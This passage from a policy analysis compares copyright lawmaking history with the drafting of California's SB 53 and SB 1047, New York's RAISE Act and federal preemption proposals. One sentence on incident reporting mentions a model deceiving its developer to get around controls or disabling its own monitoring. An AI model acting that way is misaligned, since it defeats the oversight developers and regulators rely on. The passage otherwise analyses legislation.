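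People who copied works at home had no association representing them, and the negotiators hardly discussed them. Less than a month after Congress passed the Act, two film studios sued Sony over its home video recorder. The Act's broad wording seemed to make millions of viewers infringers. In 1984 the Supreme Court avoided that result by stretching fair use, an old doctrine that allows some reasonable copying without permission. In Litman's view, the statute gave the Court no better option.

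Penalties also grew during the negotiations. *The 1976 Act Could Have Been Very Different* (Band, 2026) traces the rules on statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the owner's actual loss. The Copyright Office first proposed a limit of $10,000 for all the works in a lawsuit. After fierce lobbying by copyright lawyers, it changed the limit to $10,000 for each work. This raised the maximum for copying 100 works from $10,000 to $1 million. Later drafts raised the maximum for deliberate infringement to $50,000 per work.

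Jane Ginsburg, a law professor at Columbia, disputed that copyright owners' rights were so broad. The performance right covers only public performances, and fair use and the freedom to resell a purchased copy limit what a copyright owner can control. Litman answered that the rights were still far broader, and the exemptions narrower, than in the 1909 Act or the early drafts. That comparison supports Litman's account of the bargaining's effects, even if Ginsburg is right about how much freedom users kept.

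### A cable clause out of date on arrival

The narrowly worded exemptions became outdated, the cable television clause fastest of all. Early cable companies picked up broadcast signals and sold them by wire to homes with poor reception. The industries fought for eleven years over whether these companies owed anything for the programmes, while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and a White House office tried to mediate. The Supreme Court ruled in favour of cable in 1968 and again in 1974, and each decision gave the cable companies less reason to compromise.

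Cable operators and film studios made the final deal without the broadcasters. Cable operators could carry local stations and distant network programmes for free, and would pay a fee set by law for other distant stations. An earlier version had given broadcasters a share of the fees, but the final deal did not.

The clause relied on FCC rules from the mid-1970s, most of which the FCC and the courts soon dismantled. In 1988 a federal court held that a satellite service could not use the cable licence, because the Act defined a cable system as a facility located in a state and a satellite in orbit is not in any state. Litman called the clause the longest and least comprehensible in the statute, and said it was obsolete before it took effect.

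Litman concluded that a law meant to survive new technology needs general principles, which industry bargaining seldom produces. The Act's few general limits on copyright, including fair use, came from nineteenth-century judges. But outside experts can also draft bad law, because they may lack knowledge that the industries have. Congress took its 1980 amendments on computer software from an expert commission, and Litman wrote that the result was widely regarded as disastrous, because the commission knew too little about computers.

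### Did the users do well?

Peter Menell of the University of California, Berkeley, disputed the view that powerful interests controlled the legislation at an anniversary symposium in 2026, according to Tushnet's notes (2026, *29th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Spring Symposium*). Radio stations still paid nothing to record companies for playing their records. Cable operators did well, and jukebox businesses got a good rate partly by arguing that their industry was dying. Libraries, scholars and teachers had some success on fair use, although scientific publishers blocked more generous rules on photocopying. Menell thought the result was carefully balanced and favoured copyright owners less than people suppose.

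Rebecca Tushnet, also a copyright scholar, commented that this was largely Litman's own account framed differently, since the balance extended only to groups that were organised and took part. She seems right. Menell's list is good evidence that the richest industries did not simply dictate the Act, but every winner on the list had an organisation to bargain for it. Taking part in the bargaining apparently mattered more than wealth, since the winners included jukebox operators, who were not a giant industry.

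Menell regarded the rules that let authors take back rights they had sold as a modest gain for authors, but the Copyright Office's 1963 draft had offered them much more. Its 93-word provision would have returned those rights automatically after 25 years. The final version runs to 1,093 words, makes authors wait at least 35 years and adds procedural hurdles. Band judged that these changes neutralised the provision, to the benefit of publishers and music labels.

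Part of the bargain authors struck was never written into the statute. Litman told the symposium that publishers had implicitly promised to hand rights back to authors who waited and followed the procedure. When the time came, publishers claimed they could keep collecting royalties on existing versions of a song, and the Supreme Court agreed. The people who made the promise could not bind their companies years later.

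### The safe harbour of 1998

Internet companies took part in the copyright negotiations of the 1990s, avoiding the film companies' earlier mistake of staying away. Film and record companies wanted a law for the digital age, including a ban on tools that break digital locks. Telephone and technology companies refused to accept the bill unless it also protected them from liability for what their users copied. Courts had already held some operators of electronic bulletin boards liable for uploads they knew nothing about, although a 1995 decision had pointed the other way. Damages could be ruinous because they are counted per work. At today's ordinary maximum of $30,000 per work, a site liable for 1,000 works could owe $30 million.

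The copyright owners gave in, and the protection became section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The section is a safe harbour, which shields a firm from liability if the firm meets stated conditions. A platform is not liable for an infringing upload if it does not know about the infringement or about facts that make it apparent. When a copyright owner sends a notice, the platform must remove the file. If the user objects with a counter-notice, the platform must restore the file in less than three weeks unless the owner sues or, since 2020, files a claim with a small-claims board. The platform must also have a policy on repeat infringers and accommodate "standard technical measures", which copyright owners and platforms were expected to develop together.

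A platform has no duty to search for infringements. In a 2012 case against YouTube, an appeals court held that a platform loses its protection only if it is aware of specific infringements. General knowledge that its site contains many unlawful copies is not enough.

In 2020 the Copyright Office concluded that section 512 had become "unbalanced" against copyright holders, as Rosen reports. Piracy had grown far beyond what Congress could have foreseen in 1998. Small creators could not send enough notices to keep up, files reappeared after removal, and contesting a counter-notice in federal court cost too much. Congress had made standard technical measures part of the bargain, but 22 years later no technology qualified as one. Platforms were largely satisfied. Whether the law is unbalanced depends partly on how much one values sites that accept uploads from anybody, which could hardly exist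 if every unlawful file might bankrupt them.

It took years to see who had gained most from the deal. *Digital Copyright* (Litman, 2006), first published in 2001, presented 1998 as the year copyright owners persuaded Congress to strengthen their control. More than two decades later, Rosen argued that the lock provisions had helped most at first, while the safe harbour kept growing in importance. Both judgments were reasonable when they were made. Like the coin-machine exemption of 1909, the section 512 safe harbour became far more valuable as the business it protected grew.

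### What to expect in the drafting of AI law

Litman's rule that nothing passes without the industries' agreement is too strong for state AI law. California's legislature passed SB 1047 without such an agreement, and the bill failed only because the governor vetoed it. But AI, like copyright, is a subject that many legislators feel unable to handle alone, and much of the expertise is inside the companies. Developers will therefore probably have more influence over a bill's definitions and thresholds, which few outsiders can check, than over its stated purpose. A legislature with its own technical staff would depend less on developers.

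Exemptions will probably go to groups with representatives, such as cloud companies, universities and businesses that build on other firms' models. New York's exclusion of companies that only host or build on models fits this pattern, though it may also be sensible, since those companies did not train the models and may be unable to test them fully. Future accident victims will have the least influence, because they cannot form an association before the accident happens. Negotiators can therefore easily bargain away a right for injured people to sue.

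New companies are in a better position under California's SB 53 than they were under the 1976 Copyright Act. The Act's broad rights applied to every new business unless an exemption happened to fit it, whereas SB 53 places few duties on a new developer until it crosses thresholds for computing power and revenue. If rules tied to today's technology become outdated, the harm may fall on the public rather than on new companies.

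If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing than SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the law will not cover those models. If computing becomes cheaper, more companies will exceed the threshold, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. Lawmakers will probably hear more about the second problem. Film companies, veterans' groups and satellite services all asked Congress for relief when outdated copyright law hurt them, and developers caught by an outdated threshold would also ask for relief. No company would gain much by asking lawmakers to tighten a threshold that had become too lenient. The Attorney General cannot adjust SB 53's coverage by regulation, so correcting the threshold would probably take a new statute and another round of bargaining.

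The history of copyright damages is a reason to watch how AI safety laws count violations. If a developer skips a promised safety test on five models, a court might find one violation of SB 53 or five, each with its own fine. An amendment that treated a course of conduct as a single violation could cut the penalty by 80% in that case, and few voters would notice.

Developers may also ask for their own safe harbour, such as immunity from lawsuits if they follow recognised safety standards. Its value to the public would depend on whether those standards existed when the immunity began. Section 512 protected platforms from the start, but the technical measures meant to help copyright owners never arrived. If developers could delay the standards and keep their immunity, they would have little reason to finish them.

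## What was cut from the California and New York AI bills

Three state bills are the best record so far of what happens to strict AI safety proposals on their way into law. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, then wrote the narrower SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and the rewritten text became law in March 2026.

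The table shows what happened to eight kinds of provision in the three bills. "First version" means SB 1047 in spring 2024, the RAISE Act as introduced in March 2025, and SB 53 in July 2025, when it first required developers to publish safety plans.

| Provision | First version | Passed version | Law in force (New York's from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban | SB 1047, RAISE: yes. SB 53: no | SB 1047, RAISE: yes. SB 53: no | Neither state |
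| Shutdown capability | SB 1047: required. SB 53: developer says whether it has one. RAISE: no | SB 1047: required. SB 53, RAISE: no | Neither state |
| Liability for damage | SB 1047: state may sue for damages. SB 53, RAISE: no | SB 1047: state may sue for damages. SB 53, RAISE: no | Neither state, beyond older laws |
| Third-party audits | SB 1047: no. SB 53: yearly from 2030. RAISE: yearly from the start | SB 1047: yearly from 2026. SB 53, RAISE: no | Neither state |
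| Incident reporting | All three: includes thefts and failures that have hurt nobody yet | SB 1047, RAISE: unchanged in this respect. SB 53: mostly after harm | Mostly after harm. California: 15 days. New York: 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | All three: yes | SB 1047: employees and contractors. SB 53: staff who handle safety risks. RAISE: no | California: staff who handle safety risks. New York: no |
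| Maximum fine (first, then repeat violations) | SB 1047: 10%, 30% of model's cost. SB 53: $10 million. RAISE: 5%, 15% of computing cost | SB 1047: 10%, 30% of computing cost. SB 53: $1 million. RAISE: $10 million, $30 million | California: $1 million. New York: $1 million, $3 million |
| Coverage threshold | All three: 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 adds $100 million in revenue; RAISE adds $100 million in computing costs | SB 1047, RAISE: 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. SB 53: 10²⁶ operations and, for most duties, $500 million in revenue | Both states: 10²⁶ operations and, for most duties, $500 million in revenue |

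SB 1047 became stricter in some ways as it moved through the legislature. An April 2024 text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), exempted developers from many duties if they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities before training a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed ending that exemption and requiring audits from 2028. The bill as passed required them from 2026.

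The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature passed would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put no such requirements on cloud companies.

### The audits that SB 53 lost

SB 1047's auditors would have checked whether a developer was obeying the act, including its duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe. The audits in SB 53 were weaker from the start because they would have checked only whether a developer followed its own safety plan. The Assembly's privacy committee added the audits by a vote of 9 to 0 on July 16, 2025, over the technology industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

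Less than two months later, legislators had removed them. The signed text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires only disclosure. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and report how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new model, so a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

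The committee had already addressed the shortage of qualified auditors by postponing the first audit until 2030, four years after the rest of the law took effect, so the shortage does not explain the removal of the audit duty. A postponed duty would have taken effect automatically, but after the removal its supporters would have to win a second campaign to restore it. Illinois's audit rule, passed in 2026, shows that such a campaign can succeed, though so far only in another state.

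The loss also weakens the rest of SB 53. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety plan, but no outsider routinely checks whether the developer follows it. The Attorney General has to rely on the company's reports, on employees who come forward, or on journalists.

New York's lawmakers dropped audits from the RAISE Act before Governor Hochul had any formal say. The New York State Senate's copy of the March 2025 bill required annual audits, and the June 3 revision kept them, along with whistleblower protection. The next revision, which *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (Plural Policy, 2025) dates to June 9, contained neither, and both chambers passed it three days later. Hochul therefore did not remove the audits, although accounts of the act often focus on what she cut.

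### Reporting a theft before or after someone is hurt

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model without its developer's knowledge and try to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot get the copy back, so a warning is most useful before anyone misuses it.

The RAISE Act as passed, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required developers to report a theft of weights within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. The theft had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and the act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 had a similar rule. The July version of SB 53 was broader because it covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights.

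The signed version of SB 53 counts a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's rewritten law uses the same words.

Suppose a developer discovers on March 3 that thieves have copied its best model, and has clear evidence that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The RAISE Act as passed would have required the developer to tell the state by March 6. Under the law that replaced it, if the first person fell ill in September, the developer would not have to report the theft during those six months. Even after someone fell ill, it would have to report only once it learned that the illness resulted from the theft, which may be hard to establish if the thieves ran the model on their own computers.

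Both laws also contain a 24-hour rule for emergencies, but it applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident, so the rule does not cover it. A developer could still warn the authorities voluntarily.

San Francisco Public Press (2026) investigated both laws and described the change as a shift from early warning to documenting disasters. That is accurate for stolen weights but overstated for the laws as a whole. Both states still require a report, even if no one is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls outside a test and the episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore have to report that a model disabled its own monitoring, but would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if no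 one was hurt.

California may also have edited SB 53 in a hurry. The act's whistleblower protections define a critical safety incident to include a theft that causes property damage, while the separate definition used for developers' incident reports leaves out property damage. Legislators may have intended the difference, but it has no obvious purpose.

### A hundredfold cut in fines

The RAISE Act's maximum fines fell twice. The March 2025 bill set them at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and 15% for later violations. In June the sponsors replaced the percentages with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. The 2026 rewrite reduced these to $1 million and $3 million.

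The first change helped only the bigger spenders, because 5% of $200 million is $10 million. A developer that had spent less than $200 million faced a higher maximum than before. For a developer that had spent $2 billion, the limits changed as follows:

- March 2025: $100 million, then $300 million for later violations.
- June 2025: $10 million, then $30 million.
- March 2026: $1 million, then $3 million.

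The legislature had already cut the fine for that developer by the same proportion as Hochul later did, but the public argument was mostly about Hochul's cut.

Both fixed limits on penalties are small for a company with OpenAI's revenue. The Attorney General's power to seek a court order might have mattered more, since an order can stop conduct that a company could easily afford to be fined for. The RAISE Act included that power when the legislature passed it. The final text provides only for penalties, though it leaves other laws untouched.

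### New York's final text

The rewrite is Senate Bill 8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Its sponsor introduced it on January 8, 2026, the Assembly passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It repeals and replaces the article that the RAISE Act created, effective January 1, 2027.

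The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after Hochul signed it. She signed the replacement on March 27. Going by those dates, the original act's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was in force for about a week.

The final text adds some duties to the version that passed. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also register, disclose their main owners if they are privately held, and pay the costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The threshold for a catastrophe is now more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100.

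The new office may be the most important addition. It can make rules to implement the law and can consider requiring further reports that would help safety and transparency. That might allow it to require reports of thefts of model weights that have not yet caused harm, although a developer could argue that such a rule contradicts the statute's definition. SB 53 gave no California agency comparable power.

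### How the cuts were made

Most of the cuts in California came late. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 53 with amendments on August 29, 2025, and legislators changed the text on September 2 and September 5, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 the next day.

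The official summary for that last Senate vote, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), was partly out of date. It correctly described the new text, which let a state department only recommend changes to the law's coverage. But a few paragraphs later, it quoted Wiener's office saying that the Attorney General could adjust the coverage, which the bill no longer allowed. A senator who relied on that statement would have thought the bill was stronger than it was.

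New York's procedure gave the governor more control. A bill can wait months after passage before it reaches the governor, who can offer to sign it if lawmakers promise to pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, the following year. The RAISE Act passed on June 12 but did not reach Governor Hochul until December 9. She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

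Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Hochul at first treated her rewrite as a best offer and that legislators would not accept so much weakening. Legislative leaders then obtained a somewhat stronger version. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations than California's.

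The industry campaigned throughout this period. In the weeks before Hochul's decision, the American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the bill and sent New Yorkers text messages opposing it, San Francisco Public Press reported. Leading the Future, a super PAC with some of the same backers, attacked the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores. Ron Conway, an investor who helped fund that super PAC, also helped Hochul raise money in San Francisco.

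Supporters of the bill raised money for her too. In October Bores co-hosted a Manhattan fundraiser, attended by AI experts and engineers, that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election campaign. Donations from both sides make it harder to explain her decision by money alone. Polls found that 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received about it were in favour. But people who support a bill may not notice a later change to its definition of an incident, as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict.

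Bores and his Senate co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, presented the signed act as a victory over the technology lobby. Gounardes was franker the next month, when he told San Francisco Public Press that he had felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations. He joked that their advertisements said the act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". He said Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach to reporting, and "we could not get them to see our point of view". He called the deal a practical compromise and said he might try to repair the reporting provision later.

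### Did the industry write the new wording?

San Francisco Public Press calculated that the provisions New York took from California match the original by about 95%. That shows where New York's wording came from, but not who in California first decided that a theft of weights should count only after somebody was hurt.

The public record does not identify that person either. Wiener did not respond to a request for his correspondence with industry representatives, and legislative officials declined to release it, citing an exemption in the state's open-records law. Litman could trace the jukebox and cable clauses to particular bargains because records of the meetings had survived. For SB 53, the record shows that technology lobbyists objected to early drafts and that the final text gave them much of what they wanted. It is reasonable to infer that their objections caused the changes, but the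 claim that they drafted the wording is a guess.

Two facts are evidence against the view that the industry dictated the law. Eight business groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, were still on the official list of opponents on September 9, four days after the last amendments, though such lists can lag behind events. Newsom had also vetoed Wiener's previous bill, which gave Wiener reason to write a milder one even without lobbying. A governor's known views can weaken a bill without any negotiation that would leave a record.

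SB 1047 is better documented because Anthropic made its requests in a public letter. In 2024 it asked legislators to stop the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. The amended bill largely did this by allowing fines only if a developer's violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the legislature refused to make audits optional or to free cloud companies from the duty to identify customers, even though Anthropic was well informed and had said it might support the bill.

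Leading the Future's later behaviour shows that it preferred the final RAISE Act to the stricter version. It supported the final act while still campaigning against Bores, who had backed the stricter one, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). However, this support does not show that the group wrote the final text.

### The case for the changes

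The older reporting rules could have produced many false alarms. Under the July version of SB 53, an engineer opening a file of model weights without permission might have counted as a reportable incident. The RAISE Act's list included any "unauthorized use of a frontier model", which could include logging in with a stolen password, although the act also required evidence of increased risk. If developers sent officials hundreds of trivial reports, officials would be more likely to miss a serious one.

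That is a good reason to narrow the trigger, but not to wait for an injury. The clause on deceptive models already covers only episodes that show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and lawmakers could have applied the same test to thefts. It would have covered the theft of a weapons-capable model but not the curious engineer.

Protecting small firms is a weaker argument for a revenue threshold in New York than in California. The Assembly committee added a revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid burdening start-ups, because the bill would otherwise have covered any firm that used enough computing power. But the RAISE Act as passed applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, and few of those are small. The $500 million revenue threshold mainly helps well-funded laboratories that train powerful models before they have much revenue.

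Those laboratories are also exempt from the fines. Both states require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical incidents, but the fines apply only to large frontier developers. A laboratory with $400 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break the law but owe no fine under it.

Hochul's main public argument was uniformity. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports her saying that New York's law built on California's to create a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. Newsom had likewise offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Matching definitions save companies work and may free safety staff to study models instead of comparing statutes.

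Keeping state laws uniform can justify using the same definitions, forms and thresholds. It is a much weaker justification for lower fines, because a higher maximum in one state doesn't require a company to prepare a second set of documents. New York also kept its own deadline and created its own office, so both sides evidently accepted some differences. If states match whichever state acted first, the industry has a strong reason to concentrate its lobbying on that state.

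The sponsors' best defence is the risk of a veto. SB 1047 was stricter than anything now in force, but it protected nobody because Newsom vetoed it. If Gounardes and Bores thought the rewritten act was half as valuable as the original, refusing the deal made sense only if Hochul was more likely than not to sign the original. Her reported threat suggested that she was not. This defence does not cover the governors, who created the risk. Newsom wrote in his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but the law he signed a year later set a maximum fine of $1 million.

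### Which provisions survived

Neither state's law includes four of the eight kinds of provision: release bans, shutdown capability, liability for damage and mandatory audits. Whistleblower protection survives only in California. The July version of SB 53 covered employees and contractors generally, while the signed law's special protections cover only employees who handle the risk of critical incidents. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees.

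Both states kept incident reporting, fines and coverage thresholds, but most reports are now due only after harm has occurred, the fines are a tenth of what they were in mid-2025, and the revenue thresholds exclude some developers that earlier versions covered. Both states also kept the requirement to publish a safety framework, which costs the largest developers little. Under New York's final text, developers must describe their frameworks in more detail than under California's.

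## Moving the decision to a friendlier forum

Technology companies tried to change bills in the legislatures in Sacramento and Albany, but an industry that expects to do badly in one place can also try to get the question decided somewhere else. John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos called this forum shifting in *Global Business Regulation* (2000). A government or industry can move an issue from one organisation to another, walk out of an organisation, or pursue the same goal in several at once. Participants need separate lawyers, experts and contacts for each forum, so Braithwaite and Drahos thought only powerful players could use the strategy regularly.

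### How patents became a trade issue

Until the 1980s, countries negotiated most international rules on patents and copyright at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency in Geneva. Each member had one vote, and developing countries were in the majority. The main patent treaty required a country to treat foreign inventors as well as its own, but left it free to decide what could be patented and for how long. India, for example, allowed patents on methods of making medicines but not on the medicines themselves, so an Indian company that found another method could legally sell a cheap copy of a drug still under patent in the United States. When countries tried to revise the treaty in the early 1980s, developing countries asked for more freedom to override patents, and the talks ended without agreement.

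In 1986 Edmund Pratt, the head of Pfizer, and John Opel of IBM formed the Intellectual Property Committee, a group of about a dozen large American companies that included Merck, DuPont and General Electric. The political scientist Susan Sell traced its work in *Private Power, Public Law* (2003). The committee wanted to bring intellectual property into the world trade talks that were about to begin. Pratt also chaired a panel that advised the US government on trade negotiations, so he could also press the idea from inside. The companies recruited business federations in Europe and Japan, and in 1988 the three groups published a joint proposal that anticipated much of the final agreement.

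Trade talks suited the companies because they let countries bargain over many subjects at once. Suppose stronger patents would cost a country $300 million a year in higher drug prices, while easier access to rich countries' textile markets would earn it $500 million. At WIPO, where only patents are being negotiated, the country votes no. In a trade deal that includes both, it gains $200 million a year by accepting.

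The United States also threatened countries that held out. In 1988 it put 100% tariffs on about $39 million of Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines.

The result was the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which governments signed in 1994. It requires countries to offer patents in every field of technology, lasting at least 20 years from the application, and sets minimum terms for copyright. Every member of the new World Trade Organization had to accept it. If a country breaks the agreement and refuses to comply with a ruling against it, the complaining country can get permission to raise tariffs on the violator's goods. WIPO's treaties had no comparable penalty. Jacques Gorlin, who advised the committee, told Sell that it had obtained 95% of what it wanted. Most of what it didn't get concerned timing, since developing countries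 could delay some of the new rules for years.

Sell did not claim that the companies managed this alone. The US government was worried about its trade deficit and was looking for exports to defend. Developing countries also got concessions in return, including an end to textile quotas, though rich countries kept many of the most valuable quotas until 2005. But developing countries faced tariffs if they refused the deal, which makes it harder to call it a fair exchange.

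The companies and their allies kept seeking stronger rights after TRIPS. The agreement lets countries grant more than its minimum rights, so the United States sought stronger ones in trade deals with individual countries. Drahos compared the process to a ratchet because each deal could raise the standard but not lower it. But the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Regime Shifting* (2004), showed that weaker countries could change forums too. They took their objections to bodies concerned with health, farming, biodiversity and human rights, and in 2001 they won a declaration on medicines at the trade organisation's own meeting in Doha.

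### How a stalled bill returned as a treaty duty

The American ban on breaking digital locks took a different route, from Congress to Geneva and back. In 1995 a Clinton administration task force led by Bruce Lehman, the head of the patent office, proposed outlawing devices that defeat copy protection. The resulting bills stalled in 1996 after libraries, universities and electronics makers objected to them and telephone companies sought protection from liability.

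Lehman's team had meanwhile proposed the same idea at WIPO, where countries were negotiating a new copyright treaty. The draft that went to the December 1996 conference would have banned the devices themselves. Many delegations thought this went too far, and the final treaty does not mention devices and requires only "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against people who break the locks.

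The administration then asked Congress for a law to carry out the treaty. Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that the treaty's loose wording left room for a much milder statute, such as a ban on breaking a lock in order to infringe copyright. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 went much further. It forbids breaking a lock that controls access to a work, in most cases even for a lawful use, and making or selling tools for the purpose. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt some users from the ban on breaking locks, but not from the ban on tools. A film teacher may therefore be allowed to break the lock on a disc, but selling her the software to do it is still illegal.

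The treaty helped the bill's supporters by changing what Congress debated, though it did not oblige Congress to write section 1201 as it did. In 1996 Congress was debating whether the United States needed a ban at all, but by 1998 it was debating what kind of ban would honour an international promise, and opponents mostly bargained for exceptions.

### Floors and ceilings

For AI safety, the main shift in forum is from state legislatures, which have passed frontier AI laws, to the federal government, which has not. Preemption can set a federal floor, which lets states demand more, as the federal minimum wage does, or a federal ceiling, which stops them from demanding more. If Congress required developers to report stolen model weights within 72 hours, New York could enforce a 24-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

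TRIPS is a floor, which suited the companies behind it because the agreement gave them rights. A company that owes duties has the opposite interest and will usually prefer a ceiling. Bills rarely use either word, so a reader has to look for other signs in the text:

- **Stricter state laws.** A floor normally has a clause that preserves state laws giving the public more protection. A ceiling forbids states to add to the federal requirements or depart from them.
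- **The words that link state law to the forbidden subject.** A ban on laws "relating to" a subject covers a great deal. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, ranked "specifically regulating" as narrower than that phrase, and "expressly regulates" as narrower still.
- **The match between what states lose and what developers owe.** Some clauses displace state law only where the bill creates a federal duty. Others also displace it where federal law requires nothing.
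- **The expiry date.** If preemption expires, states regain their powers when Congress does nothing. If it does not, they need a new act of Congress.

### The executive order of December 2025

The first federal attempt to preempt state AI laws offered almost nothing in return. In 2025, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported a provision that would have blocked nearly all state laws aimed at AI, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. By November, Republicans were seeking support for similar language (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). That month, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026).

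Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. EPIC is right that an order cannot repeal a statute, but an order can still make a statute expensive to defend. This one also created no federal safety duty to replace any state law lost as a result.

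Two states retreated in the following months. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one based on consumer notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits brought by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Federal pressure doesn't fully explain the change, because Colorado's legislators had already amended the law once. The link to federal pressure is clearer in Utah, where a Republican's frontier AI bill failed in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

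In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a statute preempting some state AI laws. It argued that states should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", or penalise developers for what other people do with their models, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general child-protection laws. The technology industry praised the plan for preempting state laws on developer liability and creating no new rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

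The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, tried another route in July. It asked for comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC answered that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reported. If courts accepted the commission's theory, state laws could be overridden without a vote in Congress.

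### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte needed a Democratic partner and found one in Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On June 4, 2026, they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which combined a ban on some state laws with duties for developers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and accept audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and the sponsors' summary.

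Each large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its precautions were adequate. Illinois's auditors do not make that judgement. The organisations would be private bodies licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the federal Commerce Department. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) put the Center's proposed budget at $100 million a year, up from $15 million.

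In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and listed only two other California laws as preempted. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* accordingly reported that the draft would not override Illinois's law. But Roll Call pointed out that the text did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. State attorneys general could enforce the federal version, but states could no longer enforce or strengthen their own laws.

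The ban probably reached further than those laws. The draft defined development to include training a model, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it was safe enough to deploy. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever the state calls it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots for children might be struck down if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock thought a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be struck down, although the draft had no child-safety duty to replace it.

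Safety groups opposed the trade. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the floor set by the states into "a federal ceiling". The White House also gave the sponsors little help, because it had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but opposed it as written because of the preemption clause.

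### The FRONTIER Act

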